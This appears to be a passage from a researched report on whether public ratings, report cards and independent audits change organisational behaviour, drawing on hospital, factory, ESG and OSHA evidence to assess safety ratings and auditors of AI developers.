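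AI developers differ most from law schools in what they lose by scoring badly. Students choose a school by its rank, but nobody has shown that customers choose a model by its safety grade. How companies respond to requests for information gives a rough idea of how little they fear a low score. Like U.S. News, the Transparency Index fills in the answers for a company that supplies none, and such companies tend to score much worse. Law schools kept sending in their data because they feared falling in the ranking, but most of the companies that the Transparency Index contacted in 2025 did not agree to submit a report.

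Most of the companies in the corporate studies also faced a kind of financial pressure that some AI developers don't face. Slager and Gond chose listed companies because socially responsible investors watch them closely. OpenAI has no public shareholders, so a manager there can't tell the board that a place in a well-known stock index depends on the company's safety grade.

The decisions also differ in how much the organisation gives up. Choosing whom to admit is about as central to a law school as choosing what to release is to an AI developer, so the law school interviews are the best evidence here that a rating can affect an organisation's core decisions. But a school gives up almost nothing by taking an applicant who scored 164 instead of one who scored 160, because it has one place to fill either way and both students will pay fees. The ranking could change thousands of such choices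 because each was already close. An AI developer makes some choices like that, such as which of two safety tests to run first or whether to publish a result. Delaying a flagship model by two months would mean giving up much more, and none of the people interviewed in these studies described a rating that led an organisation to make a comparable sacrifice.

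## Experiments with public report cards and auditors

Managers can't know what they would have done without a rating, but researchers can estimate it by choosing at random who gets one. Nobody has run such an experiment on AI developers, although researchers have run several on hospitals and factories. Making ratings public led hospitals to start more improvement work, but patients' care did not always improve measurably. In India, factories polluted less after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked their auditors.

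### Published, private and missing reports in Wisconsin

In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers around Madison, Wisconsin, that buys health care jointly, published a safety report on 24 local hospitals. The report rated each hospital as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected for deaths and complications in areas such as surgery, heart care and childbirth. It came with the Madison newspaper, and some employers mailed it to their employees.

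Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared these hospitals with the state's other 98 general hospitals. They randomly assigned each of the 98 to receive either a private report on its own results or no report. About nine months later, they asked chief executives, medical directors and quality directors what their hospitals were doing to improve. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, checked the results for patients after two years.

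| Outcome | Published report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement activities in childbirth care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Improvement activities in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in childbirth care that were working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in childbirth care that were no longer low after two years | 7 of 8 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 12 |

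The first three rows matter most here because they record internal decisions. A hospital that starts a programme to reduce bleeding after delivery has decided how some of its staff will spend their time. This is close to a level 3 effect (on staff, budget and authority), which outsiders can rarely observe at an AI company.

Hospitals were randomly assigned only between the private report and no report, and those two groups differed little in the survey. The published group differed more, but it consisted of the hospitals in the Alliance's area. These hospitals were similar to the others in size and earlier results, but the Alliance, a large customer, was already pressing them to improve. Some of their extra activity may have been a response to that pressure rather than to publicity.

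The last row shows that ten of the 27 low scorers in the comparison groups (37%), whose results were not published, were no longer low after two years. Regression to the mean would explain some of that recovery. Seven of the eight low scorers with published results recovered. At the comparison groups' rate, about three of the eight would have recovered without publicity, so publicity could account for roughly four of the seven recoveries.

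The result for average scores is more fragile because it depends on one large hospital in the published group that got worse. With that hospital included and after adjusting for hospital size, the published and private groups improved by about the same amount. Without it, the published group improved more.

Hospitals responded to the report even though Hibbard and colleagues found no shift of patients towards the better hospitals. They expected it to affect their public image but not their market share. Most local doctors worked with only one hospital, so a patient who wanted to change hospitals usually had to change doctors too. But people who had seen the report were better at naming the good and bad hospitals, even two years later. A safety grade might likewise influence an AI company that doesn't lose customers over it, provided its managers care what the public thinks.

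The hospitals whose results were published also had the lowest opinion of the report. They rated the validity of its data at 2.1 out of 5, against 2.6 in the private group, and the worst performers among them were the most critical. Yet this group was doing the most to improve. So managers' complaints about a rating, which were common in the corporate interviews, are a poor guide to whether their organisation is responding to it.

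There was no sign that the extra work came at the expense of other care. When Hibbard and colleagues asked where hospitals had put most of their improvement effort, all three groups gave similar answers, such as pain control and preventing falls. The question was too broad to detect a small diversion of staff time, so the similar answers are only weak evidence against the multitask problem.

Hibbard and colleagues thought a report needs wide distribution, an obvious ranking and the prospect of a repeat to be effective. The hospitals may have been preparing for a second report, which the Alliance never published. Mehrotra, Bodenheimer and Dudley (2003) studied employers' hospital report cards in eleven communities and found that some prompted improvement, while others had less impact because employers and hospitals fought over goals, methods and publication.

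### Early and late publication in Ontario

The Ontario trial is a stronger test because it randomised publication itself. Tu, Donovan and colleagues randomly divided 86 hospital organisations into two groups (*Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, 2009). The first group's report cards came out in January 2004, and television, radio and newspaper coverage reached an estimated 12 million Canadians. The second group's came out in September 2005 with no press release.

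The cards showed how often each hospital gave heart patients the recommended care, such as aspirin within six hours of arrival. They covered 12 measures for heart attacks and six for heart failure. Nurses employed by the researchers took the data from patients' records, partly to prevent the gaming that critics had reported with New York's cardiac report cards. The researchers measured care again between April 2004 and March 2005, before the second group's cards came out.

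| Outcome | Early publication | Delayed publication | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended heart-attack care given | 57.4% → 65.6% | 56.5% → 63.6% | +1.5 points (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Recommended heart-failure care given | 54.8% → 54.6% | 51.8% → 53.6% | +0.6 points (−4.5 to 5.7) |
| Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack | 11.7% → 9.8% | 12.2% → 12.2% | −2.5 points (−4.9 to −0.1) |
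| Hospitals that said they had started work on heart-attack care in response | 73.2% | 46.7% | – |

(The differences allow for earlier results and hospital type, so they don't match simple subtraction.)

Neither of the main outcomes, shown in the first two rows, shows a clear effect. Heart-attack care improved by 8.2 points in the early group and 7.1 points in the delayed group, so a study of the early group alone might have credited the report cards with improvement that mostly occurred in both groups. The trial makes a large average effect on care unlikely, though it can't exclude an improvement of a few points.

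The fall in deaths is intriguing because the cards did not include death rates, so hospitals could not have been trying to improve a published number. Tu and colleagues suggest that many small local changes together reduced deaths. For example, ten early hospitals began to let emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without consulting a specialist. But the result was only just statistically significant, and it was one of many secondary outcomes. Two of the 18 individual measures of care improved significantly more in the early group, and about one would be expected to differ significantly by chance. The lower death rate is a reason to run another trial, but it is not strong evidence that publicity saves lives.

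### Why the hospital studies partly disagree

In both studies, publicity led hospitals to start improvement work, or at least to say they had. Their results differ on whether care then got better.

One reason is that the studies looked at different hospitals. The clearest improvement in Wisconsin was among the worst performers in childbirth care, whereas the Ontario figures average all hospitals over many measures. Many Ontario hospitals worked on only a few measures, chosen partly based on where they were weak. A hospital that greatly improved on two of 12 measures would barely raise the average.

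The Ontario comparison group also knew about the report cards. Nearly half of the delayed hospitals said they had started work on heart-attack care in response to the first group's cards, before receiving their own. The trial therefore compares hospitals whose cards were already public with hospitals that were expecting theirs, which would make the effect of publication look smaller than it was. Timing may also have reduced the measured effect, because the follow-up began only three months after the first cards came out, and the cards described care from roughly three to five years earlier.

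Some of the reported work may also have been superficial. More than half of the early hospitals said they had introduced or revised standard orders or care plans for heart-attack patients, but in patients' records, the use of standard admission orders went from 73.3% to 72.5%. A revised form may be better than the old one even if doctors use it no more often, but decoupling would produce the same pattern. The Wisconsin survey relied on hospitals' own accounts, so it could have missed the same problem.

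The Ontario trial is stronger evidence on whether publication improves care in general because its groups were assigned at random. The large improvement among Wisconsin's low scorers may be real, but the evidence comes from only eight hospitals. For AI companies, this implies that a new safety programme announced after a bad grade is a sign that managers noticed the grade, but separate evidence is needed to show whether the programme makes the models safer.

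A third trial tested feedback without publicity. In *Administrative Data Feedback for Effective Cardiac Treatment*, Beck and colleagues sent confidential report cards to 38 randomly chosen hospitals in Quebec and made another 38 wait 14 months for theirs. The main measure was the share of older heart-attack survivors who filled a prescription for beta-blockers, a standard heart drug, within 30 days of leaving hospital. It was 74% for the hospitals that got their cards early and 76% for those that waited. Both groups had improved by about ten percentage points since the period the cards described.

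This result suggests that private recommendations, such as those METR sent to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, may have little effect. But the Quebec cards were a single mailing of old statistics, whereas an embedded assessor can report new findings and answer managers' questions. The private reports in Wisconsin also seem to have helped a little in the longer run, since average childbirth care scores improved more in the group that received them than in the group with no report.

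### Who chooses and pays the auditor in Gujarat

The experiment in Gujarat, India, studied private audits for a regulator, not public ratings. The state requires factories with high pollution potential to have an outside firm measure their emissions three times a year. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as companies pay for their own credit ratings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change how auditors were assigned and paid at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' also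 earned more.

Audit results under the old system were largely made up. Auditors reported that 93% of the factories in the comparison group met the limit for particles in the air, but when engineers checked, 59% of readings were over it. Auditors put 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid an average of about 24,000, and some auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements.

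The state already had rules against this. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for filing false reports. These rules did little while the factory picked the auditor and almost nobody checked the auditor's work.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so more honest firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement in reporting.

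The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But the bonus began at every factory in the new system at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. For instance, a higher fee without checks would still have left room for bribes.

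Honest audits mattered to the factories because the regulator could punish excess pollution. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories at least once. Only factories far above the limit faced the harshest penalties, and they made the largest cuts in pollution. In a later experiment in the same state that put a direct price on pollution, factories that had to hold permits for their emissions reduced them by 20 to 30%, according to Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* Both results fit the prediction that the consequences of a score matter more than the score itself.

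Few studies in this field have changed the rules as directly as this experiment. In January 2015 the regulator issued new audit guidelines based on it, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*. The guidelines included random assignment of auditors, random checks, and fees that factories and auditors could no longer negotiate.

The lesson applies most urgently to the outside auditors that six AI companies agreed to hire by 31 December 2026. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. METR and Transluce already refuse payment from the companies they assess, which removes one source of pressure. But OpenAI chose its four assessors and can decline to invite them back.

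A public body could instead collect fees from all the companies, assign auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat a random sample of tests. Repeating tests would be fairly easy if both teams could use the model. AI assessors are few and specialised, so assigning them at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms did much the same job. A group that studies deception, for example, may know little about protecting model weights from theft.

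A second team would also be less useful for checking judgements than for checking measurements. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, so an engineer could show that an auditor was wrong. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, and no measurement could have settled that disagreement.

### Newer trials of public ratings

A trial in the Indian state of Maharashtra comes closest to testing the effect of publicity alone. The state began rating large factories from one to five stars for their air pollution in June 2017. Greenstone (2017), in *Clearing the Air*, registered a plan to assign factories at random to receive their ratings privately or have them published. Factories in both groups would know their own ratings, so any difference between the groups would come from publication. The researchers also planned to measure whether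 publishing the ratings changed how often the regulator punished polluters.

No results seem to have been published. J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India* gives a sample of 700 factories and dates of 2017 to 2019, but still describes the research as under way. Sudarshan, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Environmental Regulations Through Transparency*, report that more than 400 factories had enrolled, but do not say whether they polluted less. Researchers tend to publish striking results sooner than disappointing ones, so the delay is a mild reason to doubt that the effect was large. Two other states, Odisha and Jharkhand, had started their own star ratings by 2019, apparently without waiting for the results.

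A randomised trial in China had more encouraging results, though it tested city governments rather than companies. Publicity encouraged some cities to be more open about the environment. Several years later, those cities carried out more inspections, had fewer pollution violations and had cleaner air, according to *new paper* (Buntaine, 2025), a message announcing a follow-up study by Buntaine and three colleagues. Publicity can therefore change what an organisation does as well as what it discloses.

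### How far the results carry to AI companies

The experiments with hospitals and factories probably overstate how much outside ratings would change AI developers' decisions. All the hospitals in the Alliance's area were non-profits, and their staff already wanted to prevent bleeding after childbirth. The Gujarat factories were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million invested in each, and a regulator could cut off their electricity. Leading AI developers have far more money to spend on lawyers and lobbyists. No organisation in the experiments was asked to give up anything close to the revenue from a flagship model.

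A similar experiment on AI developers would also have too few participants. Suppose a rater graded the six companies that have appeared in every edition of the AI Safety Index, but published the grades of only three, chosen at random. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so even if publication had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the three companies with published grades improved most. The clearest possible result would therefore only just reach the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and any weaker result would be inconclusive. The other three companies would also read about their rivals' grades and might react, as the hospitals with delayed report cards did in Ontario.

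Randomising the questions would give a rater a larger sample than randomising the companies. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, contains 1,300 scores. Its team could send each company all its scores but publish only a random half, then check a year later whether the published half had improved more. This would show whether publicity adds anything to private feedback.

The result could still mislead, because companies might take effort away from the unpublished items. In the earlier multitask example with δ at 0.5, the reward widens the gap between measured and unmeasured effort by 1.0, but measured effort rises by only 0.67 and unmeasured effort falls by 0.33. A researcher who looked only at the gap would overstate the improvement by half and miss the fall in unmeasured effort. Comparing the unpublished scores with the previous year's would help reveal such a shift,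 though a new law or a new model could also change those scores.

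## Statistical studies of corporate social responsibility ratings

There are too few leading AI developers for a good experiment, but commercial agencies rate thousands of listed companies on their environmental and social conduct. Researchers have followed some of those companies for years. The ratings weren't assigned at random, so the better studies use cases where an agency started rating a company, or changed its rating, for reasons unrelated to the company's behaviour. Investors respond to the ratings fairly reliably. Companies sometimes pollute less after an agency rates them, mostly when regulators or competitors are also putting pressure on them.

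### What the ratings measure and who buys them

People in finance now usually call these ESG ratings, for environmental, social and governance. KLD Research & Analytics, a pioneer of the field, began issuing them around 1990, together with a stock index for socially responsible investors. Its analysts read company reports, regulatory filings and news stories, talked to managers, and listed each company's "strengths", such as recycling, and "concerns", such as hazardous waste. KLD now belongs to MSCI, a large financial data company that grades companies from CCC to AAA.

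Fund managers buy the ratings to choose shares or to show that a fund is following its own rules. A fund that promises to hold only well-rated companies may have to sell its shares in a company that MSCI downgrades. AI safety grades are free to read, and no comparable pool of money is known to depend on them.

An MSCI grade measures how well a company manages environmental and social risks that could affect its finances, whereas the AI Safety Index is mostly about harm to other people. MSCI compares each company with others in its industry, so a company's grade can fall because its rivals improved.

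### Firms that KLD rated for the first time

In 2001, KLD extended its ratings to the whole Russell 1000, an index of the 1,000 largest American listed companies, and in 2003 to the next 2,000. KLD chose the new companies by size, not because they had volunteered or because of how much they polluted.

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to study environmental ratings. They took each firm's pollution from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report how many pounds of certain toxic chemicals they release each year. They called a rating poor if KLD had listed at least one environmental concern and no strengths. Poorly rated firms went on to cut their emissions more than firms that KLD had rated more favourably and more than firms it had not rated.

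Most of the difference came from firms in heavily regulated industries, such as mining, chemicals and paper, and from firms that could improve cheaply. Chatterji and Toffel assumed that a firm could improve cheaply if it emitted more per dollar of revenue than was typical in its industry. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) gives examples of how small such improvements can be, including an electrical equipment maker that reduced its copper emissions by cutting its wire more accurately. This pattern across firms is what one would expect if ratings change only close decisions.

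Regression to the mean could explain part of the finding, because KLD gave concerns partly for high emissions and may have rated some firms in a year when their emissions were unusually high. The result for cheap improvements has the same weakness, because it is also based on firms with high emissions. Regression to the mean explains the result for regulated industries less well, unless emissions in those industries fluctuate more from year to year.

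KLD's concerns reflected lasting differences between firms, which limits how much regression to the mean can explain. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that the concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well, and that firms with more concerns polluted slightly more in later years. KLD's strengths did not accurately predict pollution. Raters may find it easier to recognise bad conduct than good.

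Sharkey and Bromley followed 252 firms from 2000 to 2004 and found that both poorly rated firms and those with neutral or better ratings cut their emissions more than unrated firms did. The two rated groups did not differ significantly in how much they cut. Regression to the mean should have made the poorly rated firms improve more, so this result counts against it as the main explanation. But it also casts doubt on whether a bad rating reduces emissions more than a good one.

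The size of these effects is hard to believe, though their direction is more credible. Sharkey and Bromley's estimates imply that a poor rating reduced a firm's emissions by 83%, and that emissions were also falling by 58% a year for other reasons, far faster than emissions fell across American industry. The likely cause is that Sharkey and Bromley added one pound to each firm's emissions and took the logarithm. On that scale, a firm that goes from 10,000 pounds to zero counts about 13 times as much as one that halves its emissions. A few firms that reported no emissions in later years could therefore account for much of the result.

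### When rivals are rated too

Sharkey and Bromley mainly wanted to know whether companies respond when their rivals are rated. They identified each firm's rivals by comparing the product descriptions in companies' annual filings, then calculated what share of those rivals KLD had rated. On average, KLD had rated 26% of a firm's rivals. This table shows which firms cut their emissions as that share rose.

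| Firm's own rating | Less competitive industry | More competitive industry | Less regulated industry | More regulated industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | No clear response | Cut emissions | No clear response | Cut emissions |
| Neutral or better | Cut emissions | Cut emissions | Cut emissions | Cut emissions |
| Unrated | No clear response | No clear response | No clear response | Cut emissions |

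This pattern has several plausible explanations. Customers and investors can avoid a badly rated firm more easily when they know how its rivals scored. Managers can also use the ratings to find a better firm to copy, and managers at unrated firms may expect KLD to rate them next.

In competitive industries, however, poorly rated firms with an average share of rated rivals polluted more than unrated firms. Sharkey and Bromley estimate that these firms would have polluted less than unrated firms only once KLD had rated almost half of their rivals. They suggest that the firms may have chosen to concentrate on sales and neglect the environment. The result is fragile, because only about 70 of the 854 yearly observations involved a poor rating, but it is a reason for caution about rating only a few firms in a competitive market.

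KLD's expansion raised the share of rated rivals mostly in 2001 and 2003, so the effects of other events in those years, such as the 2001 US recession, could be mistaken for an effect of ratings. Sharkey and Bromley controlled for each firm's sales and number of employees, and for a steady downward trend in emissions, but could not control for each year separately. Firms might also have misreported their emissions. If so, the reductions should have been smaller in states that inspected more factories, and they were not.

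Nearly all the leading AI developers are rated at once, in a competitive industry that California and the European Union have begun to regulate. These are the conditions in which even poorly rated firms cut their pollution. The finding also fits the earlier argument that a developer loses less by waiting when its rivals wait too. But reducing pollution was often cheap and sometimes saved money, whereas holding back a leading model can cost billions of dollars.

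Rating every firm also leaves researchers without a comparison group. Sharkey and Bromley point out that it may not be the most efficient approach, because some unrated firms respond anyway. An AI rater with a long list of smaller developers could randomly choose which ones to grade each year. It would lose some influence over the developers it left out, but it could then estimate the effect of its grades.

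### Raters who disagree

Companies face less consistent pressure when raters disagree about who is doing well. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six major ESG agencies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means two agencies would rank a random pair of companies in opposite orders about a third of the time.

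To find out why, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits from workers | 56% |
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying and another does not | 38% |
| Weight | Both consider lobbying, but one counts it for more | 6% |

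They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores in particular categories. For example, an analyst who admires a company may score its labour practices more generously.

Differences in weight explain only a small share of the disagreement between agencies, which is surprising because arguments about ratings are often about how much each topic should count. AI raters who want to send companies a consistent message should therefore start by agreeing on what counts as evidence for a practice. For example, they could agree on how much access to a model outside experts need before a rater accepts that they have tested it.

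Disagreement among raters about measurement weakens the pressure to improve any one practice. Suppose a better system for handling safety reports would cost a developer 3 units, and each rater that raises its grade in response would bring the developer a reputational benefit worth 1 unit. If all four raters would notice the improvement, the developer would gain 4 units, so it makes the change. If two of them use measures that would miss the improvement, the developer would gain only 2 units, so it keeps the old system.

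AI raters already disagree somewhat. The 2025 Transparency Index and the December 2025 AI Safety Index both covered five American companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI), and they ranked two of the ten possible pairs in opposite orders. OpenAI was ahead of Google on safety but behind it on transparency, and xAI was narrowly ahead of Meta on safety but far behind it on transparency. Much of this disagreement is probably about scope, since the indexes were designed to measure different things.

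Forcing raters to agree, however, could weaken a protection against manipulation. A company that games one rater's indicators may gain little from other raters that measure the practice differently. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure" that firms could manipulate. In a later summary of the research, Berg (2025) favours standardising what companies disclose but letting raters interpret it. AI developers could likewise report results from the same tests in the same form, and raters could still draw different conclusions from them.

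### What a changed rating does to investors

Disagreement among raters matters less if investors all follow the same one, as American ESG funds seem to. In *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings*, Berg, Heeb and Kölbel (2023) compared five major ratings and found that only MSCI's helped explain which shares these funds held. They then examined 4,679 changes in the MSCI ratings of 3,665 listed American companies between 2013 and 2020.

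Two years after a downgrade, ESG funds' stake in the company was 13.1% smaller on average. After an upgrade, it was 17.1% larger. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel think the slow adjustment suggests that managers were mainly keeping their funds within the rules and did not treat the new rating as news about the company. Share prices also moved slowly. A downgraded company's shares returned 2.37 percentage points less over the following year than they otherwise would have. Upgrades had a weaker and slower positive effect.

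The fall in share prices looks too large for the ESG funds to have caused it alone. In 2020 these funds together owned only 0.03% of the average company. For a company worth $10 billion, a 13.1% cut in that stake means selling about $400,000 of shares, whereas a 2.37% fall in the share price lowers the company's market value by $237 million. Many other investors may follow MSCI's ratings, or the downgrades may have coincided with other bad news. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found similar changes in the funds' holdings after allowing for media scandals, but acknowledge that they can't rule out every other cause.

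A change in MSCI's method offers a cleaner test. After MSCI bought KLD's parent company in 2010, it began using different indicators for different industries, so some companies' ratings rose or fell even though their conduct had not changed. Esade's *ESG ratings shape markets* uses this episode to argue that a rating can alter investors' decisions by itself. An AI safety grade might similarly affect investors' decisions about Anthropic's shares if large funds adopted rules that depended on it, but there is no sign that they have.

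### What the companies did next

Investors' reactions did little to change how companies behaved. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no significant change in companies' capital spending during the two years after an upgrade or downgrade, or in how companies managed environmental or social issues. Only governance changed, improving slightly after downgrades and tending to get slightly worse after upgrades. They suggest that governance reforms may be cheaper and less controversial than environmental or social ones. They reached the same conclusions in the 2024 version of their paper.

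Even the change in governance may not be a response to the ratings, because regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Regression to the mean would not by itself explain why environmental and social scores did not change, but governance scores may be noisier than the other two. Fabisik (2025), in *The G in ESG*, tested the governance part of ESG ratings and found several relationships that ran in the opposite direction to the one expected. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel also measured conduct by MSCI's own scores, which show how MSCI rated a company's governance and not necessarily how the company was run.

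Berg, Heeb and Kölbel's environmental result may differ from the falls in pollution after KLD's expansion because the studies tested different things. The KLD studies measured pounds of pollution, while MSCI's scores combine many environmental practices. Chatterji and Toffel also studied companies that KLD was rating for the first time, whereas most companies in the MSCI study already had a rating, which then moved up or down. An organisation may react more to its first grade than to later ones. If so, the AI Safety Index may already have had much of its effect on the six companies it has graded four times.

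Companies respond more clearly when investors ask for something specific. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2019), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, studied companies that activist investors had pressed to improve. The companies spent more on equipment to reduce their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions, and both fell. Air quality improved within a mile of their plants. Activists can choose companies that were about to improve anyway, but the researchers found that the several kinds of selection they tested for did not explain the reductions, nor did lower production or false reporting. An activist can also keep pressing until the company meets the demand, and shareholders can vote against directors who refuse, a threat that doesn't come with a C+ from a nonprofit.

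### Ratings that reward promises

A company can also raise its rating without improving its conduct. Bams and van der Kroft (2023) found that companies earned higher ESG ratings by promising better environmental and social performance, and that the promised improvements had not appeared up to 15 years later. Investors who favoured highly rated companies therefore ended up with portfolios less sustainable than the market. These investors also made it cheaper for highly rated companies to raise money, which gave companies a financial reason to inflate their ratings. The 2026 version of the paper, *Tilting the Wrong Firms*, still distinguishes between aspirations and performance.

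AI raters face a similar danger because safety frameworks consist largely of promises about future models. A developer can promise strict safeguards for a capability its models don't have yet, and keeping that promise costs nothing until they do. Companies retreated from pause commitments as they came closer to having to keep them. Raters could reduce the problem by giving less credit for untested promises and more for evidence that a company followed its framework when doing so was expensive.

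A good rating can make a company behave worse. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos studied 379 companies in the 1990s, when many people thought corporate philanthropy wasted shareholders' money. Companies that KLD rated highly for charitable giving cut it by about 25% immediately afterward, according to BYU Marriott, the researchers' business school. Regression to the mean could explain part of this, since a company may earn a high mark in an unusually generous year. But in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Lewis and Carlos attribute the cuts to the rating itself, arguing that these companies did not want to stand out for something that important people disliked.

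A top safety grade could put an AI developer in the same position if its investors or government customers see caution as a weakness. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic over limits on how its models may be used shows that this can happen. To avoid this, a rater could emphasise practices that several leading developers share, so that no company looks like the only cautious one.

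## Statistical studies of published safety and pollution records

A rating that gives credit for promises encourages companies to promise more. Some schemes avoid this by publishing facts, such as which safety rules a workplace broke, how many pounds of a chemical a factory released, or how well a car protected its driver in a crash test. American workplaces and mines became safer after this kind of publicity. But carmakers at first strengthened only the side of the car that testers crashed, and report cards on heart surgeons seem to have harmed the sickest patients.

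### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In May 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. Only about 1% of inspections led to fines that large. The releases named the company, described its violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

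OSHA did not disclose the fine threshold for its press releases, so companies had little chance to negotiate their fines down to just below it. A workplace fined $41,000 was therefore much like one fined $39,000, but was more likely to appear in the local paper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this comparison to estimate how a press release affected other workplaces that were likely to hear of it.

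Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* shows how the estimate works. It compares workplaces in the same sector as the fined one and within five kilometres of it. When the fine was just over the threshold, inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at these neighbours than when it was just under. But the regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. If press releases caused the whole difference, each one prevented

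0.45 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 1.7 violations per inspection.

Neighbours of workplaces just under the threshold averaged 2.36 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. The division also magnifies any error in the 0.45 almost fourfold, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

The direction of the effect is more certain. When Johnson repeated the analysis with made-up thresholds, the effect disappeared. Before 2009, fines above $40,000 reduced nearby violations only in the two regions that already used that threshold. The effect also weakened with distance, from about 36% within ten kilometres to 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). Workplaces in other sectors did not respond.

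Johnson calculates that OSHA would have to carry out 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The 2017 draft gave a minimum of 40, but it counted only neighbours within five kilometres. The later figure seems to include workplaces up to 50 kilometres away. According to Johnson's 2022 slides, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, those workplaces improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. The comparison probably overstates the relative effect of press releases, because it appears to count only an inspection's effect on the workplace inspected. Press releases can't replace inspections, because OSHA has nothing to publicise until an inspector finds serious violations.

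Serious accidents also seem to have become rarer, though the draft's estimate is too large to take literally. Over three years, neighbours of a workplace fined just over the threshold had 0.13 fewer accidents that killed someone or put at least three workers in hospital. Dividing by 0.26 again gives half an accident prevented per press release, but the comparison groups had only about 0.28 such accidents each.

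### What publicity did for workers

Employers seem to have improved safety mainly because they feared how their workers would respond. Johnson found large improvements where unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, and none where unions were weak. Managers also reduced other kinds of violation at least as much as the kinds described in the press release. They would probably have concentrated on the kinds it described if they had mainly feared inspectors.

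A former OSHA director recalled company lawyers saying that their clients feared a press release more than a fine, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations.

Press releases also encouraged workers to report problems. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) covers 554 releases between 2003 and 2023. It compares counties where OSHA issued a release with counties in the same state where a fine fell below the threshold for a release. Tips to OSHA about workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, or about 400 extra tips across all the releases. The effect disappeared after six months.

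The increase in tips came mostly from releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblowing programme and that news outlets covered. It was also concentrated in states with strong unions, where workers had less reason to fear retaliation. The extra tips led to 14% more tip-based inspections and 21% more recorded violations. Extra inspections can uncover more violations in total even while the average workplace is breaking fewer rules, so this is consistent with Johnson's result. But tips can't explain all of Johnson's effect, because it lasted up to three years and also appeared in inspections that OSHA had planned in advance.

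This study comes closer than most to showing that outside publicity strengthens employees' position. If the same holds for AI developers, publicity about one company's safety failures could help staff at its rivals, provided they can speak up without losing their jobs. Safety staff at AI companies generally have no union to protect them, though some are hard to replace.

### Mine records that were already public

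After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress added a mine-safety rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about finance. The rule required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, mostly listed companies, to include their serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in those reports. They also had to announce any official order about an imminent danger within four business days.

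All of this information was already public. The federal mine safety agency had published inspection results on its website since 2000, usually within a day. But anyone who wanted a company's overall record had to piece it together mine by mine, and few people visited the site.

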